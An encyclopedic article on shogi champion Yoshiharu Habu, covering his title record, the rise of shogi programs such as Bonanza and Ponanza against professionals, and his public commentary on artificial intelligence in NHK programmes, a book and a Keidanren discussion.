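# Yoshiharu Habu: shogi champion and public commentator on artificial intelligence

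## Shogi and Habu's rise to seven titles, 1985 to 1996

Yoshiharu Habu, born on 27 September 1970, is a Japanese professional player of shogi, or Japanese chess. He has won 99 major titles and more than 1,600 official games, both records, and in 1996 he became the first player to hold seven major titles at once. In the late 2010s, when computer programs could already beat every professional, he presented television programmes and wrote books about artificial intelligence. He became one of the best-known people in Japan to discuss the subject from outside the field, and people listened to him largely because of his success at shogi.

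Shogi is a game for two players, each with twenty pieces on a board of 81 squares. As in chess, the aim is to trap the enemy king. Unlike in chess, players keep the pieces they capture and can use them as their own. On any later turn, a player may put a captured piece on almost any empty square instead of moving one already on the board, which is called a drop. Because all forty pieces stay available, shogi games don't thin out to a few pieces as chess games tend to, and the last phase is usually a race between two attacks in which one slow move loses.

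Drops also widen the choice on each turn. A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position, a shogi player around 80. Web Japan's *Young Shogi Wiz Achieves Crowning Victory* (1996), a bulletin for foreign readers, put the number of enthusiasts in Japan at about 20 million and reported that many of them think the game's tactics unrivalled in complexity. (Go players might disagree.)

### How the professional game works

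The Japan Shogi Association, whose members are the professional players, runs the tournaments and trains aspiring professionals. A child who wants to turn professional finds a professional as a teacher and tries for a place in the Association's apprentice school, often at the grade of 6-kyū. The grades rise from there to 1-kyū, then from 1-dan upward, and are much harder to earn than the amateur grades of the same name. Apprentices become professionals at 4-dan, according to *「息長く第一線で活躍し続けたい」プロ棋士の夢 ついに叶えた!* (2026), an article in the university magazine HAKUMON Chuo.

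Today the last step is a league of 3-dan players, which the Association holds twice a year. Two players are normally promoted each time. Chuo University's *飛車と王将* (2015) describes a law student, Satoshi Takano, who played in a league of 33. Takano had entered the shogi school at 6-kyū in his second year of junior high school. He spent eight years working his way up and narrowly missed promotion three times before he succeeded. The student in the 2026 article needed 14 wins and 4 losses for promotion.

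Professionals play in a set of annual tournaments, the most important of which carry the major titles. For each major title, the other players compete in qualifying rounds, and the winner challenges the titleholder in a match of up to five or seven games. The winner of that match holds the title until the next year's match and uses it in place of a dan grade. The Association administers the titles with the newspapers that sponsor them, according to The Japan Times' *Japan's king of the board* (2007). There were seven major titles in 1996, and the Eiō became the eighth in 2017.

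A player who wins the same title often enough qualifies to hold it for life. The bar differs from title to title, and some set it very high: Jiji Press' *Shogi Star Fujii Becomes 3rd Player to Earn “Eisei” Ryuo Status* (2025) counts only three players who have ever reached it for the Ryūō. Qualification comes during a career, but players usually take up the lifetime title itself only on retirement. These were the seven titles of 1996, in the order in which Habu first won them (he would qualify for the lifetime title in all seven, in 2017):

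| Title | Literal meaning | Match | Habu's first win | Wins needed for the lifetime title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryūō | Dragon king | Best of seven | 1989 | Five in a row or seven in all |
| Kiō | King of the board | Best of five | 1991 | Five in a row |
| Ōza | Throne | Best of five | 1992 | Five in a row or ten in all |
| Kisei | Sage of the board | Best of five | 1993 | Five in all |
| Ōi | King's rank | Best of seven | 1993 | Five in a row or ten in all |
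| Meijin | Master | Best of seven | 1994 | Five in all |
| Ōshō | King (the piece) | Best of seven | 1996 | Ten in all |

### Apprentice and professional

Habu learned the moves from classmates in his first year of primary school. In the summer of 1978 his mother entered him in a tournament at the shogi club in Hachiōji, the Tokyo suburb where the family lived, and he was eliminated after one win and two losses. From that October his parents took him to the club every weekend. In a 2006 interview, Gakusei Shinbun's *Yoshiharu Habu*, he recalled that the club was a place to leave him while they shopped. Three years later, at eleven, he was an amateur 5-dan, and in April 1982 he won the national championship for primary-school children.

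He entered the apprentice school that December, aged 12, as a pupil of Tatsuya Futakami, who had once taken the Ōshō title from Yasuharu Ōyama, the dominant player of the post-war decades. Habu went from 6-kyū to 1-dan in thirteen months and earned four of those promotions with six straight wins each. He reached 4-dan three years after entering the school.

Setting that against Takano's eight years is a little unfair. The league Takano played in dates only from 1987, and before then a 3-dan could go up on a good enough run of results at any time of year. Habu's run was 13 wins and 4 losses. It still made him a professional on 18 December 1985, at 15, in his last year of junior high school. Only Hifumi Katō and Kōji Tanigawa had turned professional at that stage of their schooling before him. (English-language accounts sometimes give his age as 14, which his date of birth rules out. The 12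 in Web Japan's account is his age on entering the apprentice school.)

Habu stayed in school while he competed. Each game took a whole day, and he told Gakusei Shinbun that he missed three or four days of class a month. All his opponents were older, and he often knew their faces but not their names. He did not assume that turning professional would earn him much money.

In his first full season, Habu had the best winning percentage of any professional. In the season that ended in March 1989, when he was 18, he led all professionals in games played, games won, winning percentage and longest winning streak, and the Association named him player of the year. He also won that season's NHK Cup, a televised knockout tournament, by beating four men who had held the Meijin title, Ōyama, Katō, Tanigawa and Makoto Nakahara. In a move against Katō that fans still discuss, he dropped a silver, a piece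 of middling value, deep in the enemy camp where Katō could simply take it, and the game ended a few moves later.

### The first title and the Habu generation

A teenager's best chance of a title was the Ryūō, as Noboru Tamaru, himself a 9-dan, explains in *羽生善治19歳も渡辺明20歳も実現「竜王ドリーム」が2026年に* (2026). A newcomer needs at least five seasons to earn a challenge for the Meijin, because players must climb through five classes and can rise at most one a year. The *Yomiuri* newspaper created the Ryūō in 1987 and openly announced the prize money, 26 million yen for the first winner. The Ryūō also has classes, but the winner of even the lowest one enters that year's eleven-player final tournament, so a young player on a winning streak can reach the title match in a single season.

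Habu reached the title match in 1989 as a 6-dan from the third of six classes. The holder was Akira Shima, who ran a private four-player study group that included Habu. Habu won the match 4–3 and, at 19 years and 2 months, became the youngest titleholder in shogi up to that time. According to Tamaru, he said afterwards that he was worried about whether he could live up to the weight of the position. Nobuyuki Yashiki broke the record within a year by winning the Kisei in 1990 at 18 years and 6 months, and his record stood until 2020, according to Jiji Press' *藤井七段が最年少タイトル 17歳11カ月、棋聖位獲得* (2020). Habu also lost his title within a year, when Tanigawa beat him 4–1 in the 1990 match.

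The other two members of Shima's group were Toshiyuki Moriuchi, thirteen days younger than Habu, and Yasumitsu Satō. The three had been playing each other at children's tournaments since primary school, along with Manabu Senzaki, another future professional. So many strong players were born within those few years that the shogi world calls them the Habu generation.

The players in Habu's study group practised together and then met in title matches. They sometimes stood in his way, as when Satō beat him for the Ryūō in 1993. But Habu told Gakusei Shinbun that he did not really think of them as rivals, and that he did not believe he had become strong on his own. Moriuchi has similarly said that what was great about Habu was how he got stronger as the people around him did. Both men had reason to be polite about each other, but the study group makes their account plausible.

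### Seven titles

After losing the Ryūō, Habu had no title for about four months. He won the Kiō in March 1991 and held it for the rest of the decade. In 1992 he won the Ōza from Bungo Fukusaki, then took the Ryūō back from Tanigawa 4–3. Winning the Kisei in July 1993 gave him four titles at the age of 22 years and 9 months, and no one reached four titles at a younger age for the next 28 years (Jiji Press, *将棋の藤井聡太、最年少四冠 竜王奪取、19歳3カ月*, 2021). He also won the Ōi that summer, but then lost the Ryūō to Satō and went back to four titles for half a year.

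The Meijin title was slower to reach because a challenger first had to climb a ladder of classes. Habu entered the top class in April 1993, won that class at his first attempt, and beat Kunio Yonenaga for the title in June 1994. In December 1994 he regained the Ryūō title from Satō, 4–2. He then held six of the seven titles, all except the Ōshō, which Tanigawa held.

The Ōshō match ran from January to March 1995, and Tanigawa won it in the seventh game. The earthquake of 17 January had wrecked his native Kobe during the match. A beaten challenger has no right to a rematch, so Habu had to win the qualifying league against the other leading players again. Meanwhile, he had to defend each of his six titles on its own date, and losing any of them would have ended his attempt to hold all seven.

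Habu kept all six titles, won the league, and began another match against Tanigawa in January 1996. He completed a 4–0 win on 14 February and, at 25, held the Ryūō, Meijin, Kisei, Ōi, Ōza, Kiō and Ōshō together. By Web Japan's count, he had then won 24 title matches and 76% of all his games, and his prize money had passed 100 million yen in each of the three years from 1993.

Other players had held every title at once, but when there were fewer titles. Kōzō Masuda held all three in 1957, and Ōyama held all five in the early 1960s. The number of titles rose to six in 1975 and seven in 1983. Before Habu, Nakahara had come closest to holding them all since that expansion began, with five of the six in the 1970s.

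Some arithmetic shows why holding all seven titles looked out of reach. A full year's cycle has four best-of-seven matches and three best-of-five. If a player wins each game with probability *p*, and *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of winning a best-of-seven is *p*⁴(1 + 4*q* + 10*q*² + 20*q*³), and the chance of winning a best-of-five is *p*³(1 + 3*q* + 6*q*²). At 76% a game, Habu's rate against all opponents, those chances are about 94% and 91%, and the chance of winning all seven matches is about 58%. But title-match opponents are better than the average professional. At 65% a game, the chance of winning all seven drops to about 18%, and at 60% to 8%. This calculation treats games as independent and leaves out the qualifying rounds that a player must win to challenge for any title he doesn't yet hold. It also assumes that he stays fresh, in a life Habu compared to a marathon with no season. The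 matches run through the whole year, some of them overlapping, and a best-of-seven game usually takes two days.

He held all seven titles for 167 days. In that time he defended the Kiō, and then the Meijin against Moriuchi. On 30 July 1996 Hiroyuki Miura, a 22-year-old 5-dan, beat him 3–2 for the Kisei. Tanigawa took the Ryūō from him again later that year. By then Habu had already won enough to qualify for his first lifetime titles. Guinness World Records' *First shogi player to win the seven major lifetime titles (traditional titles)* dates the earliest, the Kiō, to 8 March 1996. That looks a year late, since he won his fifth Kiō in a row in early 1995 and his fifth Kisei that summer.

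Ratings suggest that the sweep was not the result of a freak season. In *将棋名人のレーティングと棋譜分析*, the shogi programmer Hiroshi Yamashita (2014) calculated players' strength from their results in two ways, and both put Habu first for the previous twenty years, a period that begins around the time of the sweep. Yamashita also used two shogi programs to analyse 6,500 games, and estimated from the quality of the moves that Habu was perhaps 230 rating points stronger than Ōyama, enough to win nearly four games in five. This estimate deserves more caution than the ratings based on results, because later players can learn from everything earlier players worked out, and the analysis does not account for who worked it out first.

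Kiyokazu Katsumata, a fellow professional, has described Habu as someone who borrows the strengths of different past masters as the position requires, which makes him hard to prepare for. The public preferred the phrase "Habu magic". The Japan Times uses it for his style in general and says the style has won a huge following. Among players, it more often means a strange late move that rescues a game he seemed to be losing.

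The sweep made Habu known well beyond shogi followers. In March 1996 he received the Prime Minister's Award, and Web Japan described him to readers abroad as a young superstar. Ten years later he spoke of the seven titles matter-of-factly, as a milestone rather than an end, and said he tended to forget individual games. From 1996 on, journalists also asked him about subjects other than his next match. That year the Association's own yearbook, rather than a journalist, asked players when a computer would beat a professional, and Habu answered 2015.

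## Habu and the rise of shogi programs, 1996 to 2017

Other professionals who answered the 1996 yearbook's question did not share Habu's date of 2015. Moriuchi expected a computer to beat a professional in 2010. Yonenaga, who had lost the Meijin to Habu two years earlier, answered that it would never happen, and Katō did not expect it either. (Some later accounts have Habu predicting his own defeat, but the question was about professionals in general.)

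Earlier forecasts had been much too cautious. Takizawa recalls in *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* that when the first shogi program appeared in 1974, people expected programs to take about 50 years to reach amateur 1-dan, the level of a good club player. By 1995 Hiroyuki Iida, a shogi professional turned computer scientist, judged that the best programs were already there. Hitoshi Matsubara, who had been writing shogi programs since 1977, reports in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* that they gained about one grade every two years from then on. At that rate they would pass the top amateurs around 2007, which left eight years to climb through the professional ranks by 2015. Habu's guess of 2015 was therefore sensible, whether or not he reached it this way.

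In May 2002 Habu told ChessBase (2002) that programs were about as strong as an amateur 4-dan, "still far from the professional level", but already better than the best players at solving mating problems. Those problems suit a computer because every attacking move must be a check, which leaves only about five possible moves a turn. In 2004 Takizawa named Habu as one of the few professionals who gave the programs much credit.

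### How a program chooses a move

The search part of a program works through every move for one side, every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. With about 80 legal moves a turn, there are about 41 million positions to consider when looking four turns ahead. The program scores the positions at the ends of these lines and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

Once a shogi program finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. That alone can cut the effective choice from 80 moves a turn to about 9, according to Kunihito Hoki in *ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, and further shortcuts reduce it to a little over 2 in theory. A program that examines 500,000 positions a second could then look 18 turns ahead in one second. In practice, however, Hoki found that each extra turn multiplied the thinking time by about three in the opening and five in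 the endgame.

The search usually has to stop long before checkmate, so the program needs an evaluation function to score the position it has reached. In chess, the piece count accounts for most of the score. In shogi, the program must weigh the count against the safety of the kings, and the right balance shifts during the game. Losing a rook early is often a disaster, but it may not matter when both players are racing to checkmate.

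Programmers used to set these values by hand, which required a good knowledge of both shogi and programming. Many programs also used shogi knowledge to discard unpromising moves before searching. Matsubara explains that chess programmers had tried this in the early days and found that the right move was often among those they had discarded.

### Bonanza

Hoki was a chemist at Tohoku University who worked on controlling chemical reactions. He came across the literature on computer chess in the summer of 2004 and decided to write a shogi program, Bonanza, that would consider every legal move, as chess programs did. That winter he applied the mathematics he used in his chemistry research to the evaluation function. He had a computer find weights that made the program choose the same moves as strong players, rather than setting the weights himself.

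In an invented example with only two features, a program gives 100 points for each pawn it is ahead and 30 points for each gold or silver next to its own king. In some position, an expert brings a silver back beside the king, but the program gives a higher score to moving a gold away from the king to capture a pawn.

| Move (invented example) | Pawns ahead | Defenders by the king | Score at 30 per defender | Score at 60 per defender |
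|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's move | 0 | 3 | 90 | 180 |
| Pawn capture | 1 | 1 | 130 | 160 |

At 30 points per defender, the capture scores higher than the expert's move. Above 50, the expert's move scores higher, and at 60 it leads by 20 points. But in another game an expert may take the pawn and give up the defenders, which favors a lower weight. The computer looks for the weights that produce the least disagreement with the experts' moves across all the games.

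Hoki expressed the disagreement as a sum over every sampled position and every legal move the expert did not play:

*J* = Σ *T*(score of the other move − score of the expert's move)

If *T* is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, *J* counts the moves that the program wrongly prefers. Hoki made *T* rise smoothly instead, so that small changes in the weights would change *J*, and adjusted each weight slightly in whichever direction reduced *J*. The curve flattens out on both sides, so lowering the score of a move that is already rated terrible barely reduces *J*. He also kept the total value of the pieces fixed, because otherwise the computer could eliminate every disagreement by setting all the weights to zero, and added a penalty on large weights. The scores came from a short search after each move, not from the position alone as in the table.

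Bonanza had about 10,000 weights, which Hoki fitted to 30,000 professional games and 30,000 from an online shogi club. Many of the weights score the king's position together with two other pieces. The Government of Japan later explained the idea to foreign readers with a drawing of pieces at the corners of a triangle, which earns 10 points if it has the right shape.

The computer calculated values of 106 points for a pawn, 527 for a gold and 700 for a rook. Some other values were odd. With the king on one square near the middle of the back rank, the score for an enemy rook ranged from −400 to +350 and changed sharply between neighbouring squares, presumably because few of the games included such positions.

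Hoki also compared Bonanza's search with the three moves professionals had considered in the same position. Bonanza searched nearly 100 million positions, 43% of them arising from a rook move the professionals had not considered, but it chose one of their three moves.

Hoki released Bonanza free of charge in June 2005, and it won the world computer championship in May 2006. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (Takizawa, 2020) dates the start of the programs' rapid improvement to about 2005. Faster computers helped too, but other programmers soon adopted Hoki's method, which strongly suggests that it worked better than setting weights by hand.

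### From the 2005 ban to Akara

Professionals had already been losing to programs in handicap games, and the handicaps were shrinking. In 2003 Katsumata, then a 5-dan, lost after starting without his rook and bishop. In 2004 he lost with only his rook removed. In September 2005 a program called TACOS played a professional, Takanori Hashimoto, with no handicap. It was ahead through the opening and middle game, but Hashimoto came back to win.

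Yonenaga, by then the Association's president, responded by barring professionals from playing programs in public without permission. According to the professional Kazuki Kimura (2018), in *人工知能について思うこと*, Yonenaga feared for the profession's reputation but also wanted any such match to be a big, sponsored event. He later named a minimum fee of 100 million yen a game. He said that a professional's loss to a computer was a big deal, while a win was not news.

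The first big event took place on 21 March 2007, when Akira Watanabe, the Ryūō titleholder, played the program Bonanza. The game was close until the last phase, when Bonanza attacked too soon and lost. In the *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* on 26 March, Habu rated Bonanza at 2-dan in the apprentice school, two grades short of a professional. This was well above the amateur 4-dan of 2002, because apprentice grades are much harder to earn. His rating was still lower than the close game suggested, and Bonanza came only fourth in that year's computer championship.

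To mark its fiftieth anniversary, the Information Processing Society of Japan planned to have a shogi program beat a women's professional, then a male professional, and finally, in the anniversary year of 2010, a top player. The organisers hoped that player would be Habu. Only the first match took place, because one sponsor pulled out and the 2008 financial crisis deterred the others.

The society's program, Akara, combined four existing programs that voted on each move. Gekisashi, the reigning computer champion, had three votes, and Bonanza, GPS Shogi and YSS had two each. If all four chose the same move after about two minutes, Akara played it. Otherwise they searched further and voted again, for up to eight minutes. The system ran on more than 100 computers. On 11 October 2010, at the University of Tokyo, it beat Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's professional, in 86 moves before more than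 750 spectators.

Professionals thought Shimizu was level or better until she ran short of time, while Akara's own evaluation showed it ahead throughout. The organisers had given her copies of the four programs to practise against. Some people still objected that four against one was unfair, which puzzled Matsubara, who regarded the programs as parts of a single system. The win did not settle whether a program could beat a top professional, because women's professionals have a separate category and Habu, in his 2002 interview, put their success rate against the men at about 30%. Matsubara now expected a program to beat a top professional by 2015 at the latest.

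### Habu's titles, databases and chess

Habu kept winning during this period. He took 69 major titles from 1997 to 2016, including the Ōza every year except 2011, when Watanabe ended his run of 19 in a row. In July 2012 he defended the Kisei for his 81st title, breaking Ōyama's record of 80. He had more trouble with the Ryūō. In 2008 he led Watanabe 3–0 and needed one more win to complete the set of seven lifetime titles, but he lost the next four games.

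Noboru Kosaku's *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* measures the effect of programs on professional play from 2011 onward, because several programs were by then close to the top human level. When Habu wrote about computers in June 2012, he focused on databases. In *情報化の時代に*, a column for the Information Processing Society's magazine, he described searching some 80,000 recorded games by player or opening. He mostly looked at recent games, but he had also gone through many of Kōzō Masuda's from the 1940s to the 1960s, and was shocked to find that Masuda already played at a modern pace, perhaps 30 or 40 years ahead of everyone else. He thought nobody at the time could have understood what Masuda was doing, and concluded that true pioneers go unrecognised.

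He valued the database partly because memory is unreliable in shogi, where moving one pawn by one square can change everything. But he also saw that it was becoming less complete. New ideas used to appear in official games, and other players would then look for answers. Now players sometimes settled an idea through private study before anyone had played it, so the database had no record of it. Habu wanted some other way of preserving that work. The column doesn't discuss programs that learn from game records, though Hoki had built Bonanza from much the same material.

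Habu also played chess, a game computers had already changed. He taught himself from a book in the early 1990s and began playing regularly around 1996, usually one or two games a month with Jacques Pineau, a French player living in Japan. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Habu became a FIDE Master in 2004 and reached a rating of 2415 in February 2014, which was impressive for a spare-time player but well below grandmaster strength. He told ChessBase that the changing tempo of chess unsettled him, whereas a shogi game only accelerates. In November 2014 he played Kasparov, by then retired, in two 25-minute games and lost both. Dwango, the internet company behind the match, was also pitting shogi professionals against computers.

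### The Denōsen and the Meijin's defeat

Those contests were the Denōsen, or "electric king" matches. Yonenaga played the first in January 2012, at 68 and long retired, against a program called Bonkras. He spent months looking for its weaknesses and began with an unusual king move meant to take the program out of its recorded openings. He lost in 113 moves. Kimura says professionals still could not tell how strong the programs were.

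They found out from 2013 onwards.

| Year | Professionals | Program wins | Professional wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Yonenaga | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013 | Team of five | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | Team of five | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2015 | Team of five | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | Amahiko Satō | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On 30 March 2013 Shin'ichi Satō became the first active professional to lose to a program in the series when he was beaten by Ponanza, written by Issei Yamamoto. Three weeks later GPS Shogi, running on more than 600 computers, beat Hiroyuki Miura, who had ended Habu's seven-title reign. For 2014 the organisers limited each program to a single computer and let the professionals practise against the exact version they would face, but the programs did even better. Habu told the *Asahi Shimbun* that he had found the programs extraordinarily strong.

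The professionals' 3–2 win in 2015 was only a partial exception to the programs' rise, because two of the three wins came from known flaws. One program could not handle a player's choice not to promote a bishop, and another lost to a trap that amateurs had already found. That October the Information Processing Society ended its project, saying that programs had caught up with the top professionals.

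By that standard, Habu's forecast was right to the year. Taken literally, the answer to the yearbook's question was 2013, or 2010 if Shimizu counts, which would make Moriuchi's forecast exactly right. Professionals and programmers also disagreed at the time. In 2014 Kimura heard Iida say that a program could give professionals a rook and still win, and wondered what on earth he was talking about.

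The broadcasts also introduced the public to evaluation functions. From 2013 Dwango showed a running score in which a pawn was worth about 150 points and 9999 meant checkmate. Beginners could follow who was winning, but commentators hated having the computer contradict them on air. Some viewers later complained that the score spoiled the suspense.

Habu never played a program in a public match, and the Association approved few such matches between 2005 and 2017. He came closest in 2016, when he entered the Eiō, then a new tournament whose winner would face the top program the following spring. He lost in the semi-final to Amahiko Satō, who had taken the Meijin title from him a few months earlier and went on to win the tournament.

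By that autumn, a program stronger than any professional could run on a phone, and players began to suspect one another of cheating. In October 2016 the Association suspended Miura on suspicion of consulting software during games, days before he was due to challenge for the Ryūō. Miura denied it. After a magazine reported Habu's view of the case, Habu publicly confirmed that he had called it close to grey. He added that guilt and innocence would both be hard to prove, and that the basic principle was not to punish on suspicion. In December an independent panel cleared Miura, reporting that it had found no evidence of cheating. The Association apologised to him, and Tanigawa, by then its president, resigned.

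Satō met Ponanza on 1 April and 20 May 2017, with five hours' thinking time for each side. The organisers chose five hours because three seemed too short for a human and six too tiring. Ponanza won both games, the first in 71 moves. It was the first time a program had beaten a reigning Meijin, and Dwango ended the series after the match. Speaking in January 2018, Kimura did not expect any professional to want to challenge a program again.

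## Habu's NHK programmes, books and lectures on AI, 2016 to 2018

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, 4–1. DeepMind's *The Podcast* puts the audience at more than 200 million and describes the win as about ten years ahead of expectations. (DeepMind also counts it as the first win by a program over a professional, but AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in October 2015.)

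Two months later, on 15 May, the public broadcaster NHK showed the documentary "Angel or Devil: Yoshiharu Habu Explores Artificial Intelligence". Habu was the reporter and travelled to meet people building AI systems. In London he interviewed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and a former chess prodigy.

Habu was an obvious choice for NHK. Viewers recognised him, and he could follow an explanation of how programs search for moves because he had spent thirty years doing something similar in his head. He had taken shogi programs seriously when many of his colleagues did not, and he still held four titles.

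NHK's *Evolving Artificial Intelligence*, an English-language documentary from July 2016, was probably a version of the same programme. It covers cancer detection, transport, virtual relationships and the danger that AI might "run amok". NHK broadcast a sequel in Japan on 25 June 2017 and another in 2018. The English-language *AI: Into the Real World*, from October 2017, starts with the defeat of chess and shogi champions, then turns to uses of AI outside games. Its examples include a Japanese taxi company that carried 20% more passengers after a program began predicting demand, and American courts that use AI to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. NHK's summary describes AI as setting prison terms, which is an overstatement, since judges normally treat such a score as one consideration among several.

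### The Core of Artificial Intelligence

In March 2017 Habu and the NHK team published a short book, *Jinkō chinō no kakushin* ("The Core of Artificial Intelligence"). Its first chapter is about thinking by subtraction. Habu usually says that on each turn a shogi player immediately discards nearly all of the 80 or so legal moves and calculates the two or three that remain. Considering three moves a turn instead of 80 reduces the number of sequences ten turns ahead from about 10 million trillion to 59,049.

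AlphaGo also had to rule out most moves, because Go offers roughly 250 a turn. DeepMind used deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. One network learned from about 30 million positions in strong amateurs' games which moves were worth examining, and another learned to estimate who was winning. Habu took this as a sign that machines were catching up with the human way of thinking. Bonanza had succeeded without filtering out moves in this way, because hand-written filters were too crude, but AlphaGo's learned filter was better.

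In the second chapter, Habu says that people do the subtracting with their aesthetic sense (*biishiki*), the feeling that a move or position looks right. A player develops this sense over thousands of games and uses it before starting to calculate. He presents it as something people have and AI lacks.

That is hard to reconcile with the first chapter. If aesthetic sense is what lets a player discard most moves without calculating them, AlphaGo's first network had it, and acquired it much as a player does, from a large number of games. If Habu means the experience of finding a move beautiful, the network presumably lacked it. But then good play doesn't require that experience, even though Habu used it to explain good play.

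He also connects aesthetic sense with fear. A position that looks right to a professional usually looks safe too, and players avoid moves that expose their king. Habu says a program has no fear, so it finds good moves where people do not look. People who followed the Denōsen had made similar remarks about the programs that played in it.

A less psychological explanation is that people overlook more than programs do. A person who calculates a few dozen lines will sometimes miss one, and in shogi a single missed check can lose the game, so it makes sense to keep the king safer than strictly necessary. A program that examines millions of positions a second misses less and can manage with a smaller margin. On this view, human fear is partly good judgement about one's own reliability. Earlier programs were also less bold. Hoki fitted Bonanza to experts' games, so it must have copied some of their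 caution. Programmers later trained their programs increasingly on the programs' own games and calculations, which would have weakened that influence.

The rest of the book moves beyond board games. The third chapter deals with emotion, ethics and creativity, the fourth with language and whether anyone can build an AI that does everything, and the fifth with how people should live with AI. Game-playing AI soon became more general. AlphaGo could play only Go, but in December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. AlphaZero was still far from being able to do everything, but the same method worked for all three games.

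### Reading three moves ahead

Habu's account of human thought has two parts, subtraction and calculation. In a TEDxTokyo talk that never mentions AI, he explains calculation through what shogi players call three-move reading: I do this, the other side does that, and then I do this. He applies it to his audience's decision to come. If they attend, they hear interesting people and use what they heard in new work, but if they stay at home, nothing changes and they run out of ideas. People compare the two sequences, usually without noticing, and pick one.

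Habu says reading three moves ahead is harder than it sounds because people go wrong on the second move, the other side's reply. A seller who wants to close a deal expects that if he cuts the price, the customer will be pleased and they will agree. But the customer may care more about quality, continuity of supply or a long relationship. The seller has put himself in the customer's place but kept his own values. If the second move is wrong, reading hundreds of moves beyond it is worthless.

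A shogi program follows the same steps but largely avoids this trap. Whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the program can reverse the sign of its evaluation to get the opponent's. It may misjudge the position, but its assumption about the opponent's goal is correct. A negotiation has no such shared score, which is a good reason not to infer from a program's skill at shogi that it would deal well with people.

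Because the branches multiply so fast, Habu adds what he calls a bird's-eye view. It works like a map that shows a visitor the hall is somewhere near Shibuya station, which avoids long detours. The visitor still has to walk and take a lift to the right floor, so intuition and step-by-step logic have to work together, like the two wheels of a cart. The wide view also helps a player see when a safe-looking choice leads to slow, certain defeat and a riskier one is better. Habu therefore associates human play with fear but does not think good players simply obey it.

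### Open source and the black box

On 7 July 2017 Habu took part in a discussion at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The other participants were Yūichirō Anzai, a cognitive scientist who chaired the government's council on AI strategy, and Kenichiro Yamanishi, the chairman of Mitsubishi Electric. Keidanren was promoting "Society 5.0", a government plan to use data, AI and robots to address problems such as Japan's labour shortage. Keidanren's *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係* records the discussion. It is the best source for Habu's views in this period because he had to answer people who disagreed with him or wanted more detail.

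He began by explaining how programs for different games had improved. Deep Blue, he said, relied on millions of recorded chess games and on hardware that examined 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo grew out of image recognition and treated the board as a picture. Shogi programs improved mainly through shared software. Programmers posted their programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and others improved them and posted the new versions. Many contributors were not strong players, and they included a chemist and a legal expert.

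This is a good lay summary with a few inaccuracies. Deep Blue's designers drew on a collection of about 700,000 games, not millions, and the machine's speed mattered far more than the games did. Ponanza, which had just beaten the Meijin, was not open source. But in May 2017 the program elmo, built on publicly available code, won the world computer shogi championship ahead of Ponanza, which supports Habu's main point. He also said that a new program was thought to beat a year-old one nine times in ten. That win rate implies a gain of about 380 rating points in a year, more than Yamashita's estimate of the gap between Ōyama and Habu.

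Anzai, by contrast, said that deep learning had contributed greatly to shogi programs. In July 2017 that was mostly wrong. The leading programs still used evaluation functions descended from Hoki's method, and a version of Ponanza that added deep learning had finished second to elmo. The claim became more accurate after AlphaZero appeared five months later, and in 2020 Business Insider Japan published an interview with Habu titled *Shogi Master Yoshiharu Habu Reveals How Deep Learning Is Transforming the Game*.

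Anzai then asked how to transfer such methods to other fields. Habu replied that board-game programmers did this all the time, and that shogi programs had taken their search from Stockfish, a chess program. In 2018 the shogi programmer Yu Nasu designed a small, fast neural network for evaluating positions, and Stockfish in turn adopted the idea in 2020.

Habu worried that deep learning was a black box, in that people could see the results but not how the system reached them. He said that new technology normally spreads because someone can explain to new users how it works, so deep learning would need some mechanism or person to explain it.

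He could have said the same of the programs he had just praised. Anyone could download an open-source shogi program and read every line, and programmers could use the code to improve it. But by 2017 a leading evaluation function had more than 100 million weights, and a player could not learn from reading them why a particular move was good.

### Moves that players adopt without understanding

Habu said that improving at shogi means getting better at telling at a glance whether a position has a good or bad shape. He said shogi programs kept showing players moves they would once have rejected, which widened the range of what they could accept as beautiful. He expected something similar outside shogi, because people were constantly seeing information selected by AI, which might already have changed their taste without their noticing.

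Habu said that two programs could play a game a second and that nearly all of those games meant nothing to a human reader, but that among 10,000 or 100,000 of them there would be a brilliant idea. Sometimes it was an opening that players had used 50 or 100 years earlier and then abandoned. When players checked such openings with software, they found that some were not so bad, so they had evidently been rejecting playable moves on aesthetic grounds for decades.

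Yamanishi asked whether players understood why these moves were good before they played them. Habu answered that, at a fundamental level, they probably did not. He said that a person could not have found some of the moves in a hundred years of thought, and that players would take in what they could.

This admission from the holder of three major titles complicates Anzai's view of explanation. Anzai said that people can explain why they chose a move because they think in language, but a shogi program cannot. Habu had said a few minutes earlier that people working only among themselves could not see how they were choosing, and that comparison with a program made their strengths and weaknesses easier to see. If most discarding happens before conscious thought, a player can explain only the choice among the two or three remaining moves.

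Adopting a move without understanding it is reasonable as long as the game follows the program's analysis, and the trouble starts when the game departs from it. In Shingaku Soken (2026), Habu has since described experienced players who become disoriented when an opponent leaves the lines they prepared with AI. In 2017 he was already less enthusiastic than the teenage professional Sōta Fujii, who called software that rates positions revolutionary. The Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ) quotes Habu as saying that nobody yet knew the best way to use it or what harm it might do, and that "just how much it will benefit people is a mystery".

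### Comparing people with machines

Anzai doubted that the comparison made sense. A lion runs faster than a person, he said, but nobody concludes that lions are superior. He separated AI with a fixed purpose, such as winning at shogi, from AI that would match people at everything. He said the first kind was becoming practical, but the second faced many obstacles because researchers had made almost no progress on emotion and social ability, which children develop through contact with other people.

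Habu thought the biggest difference between AI and people was that AI could not learn and draw conclusions at the same time. A person who had never seen a drone could look at a few and recognise the next one, but an AI with no drones in its training data could not. Because the world is full of unfamiliar things, he questioned whether society should depend completely on such systems.

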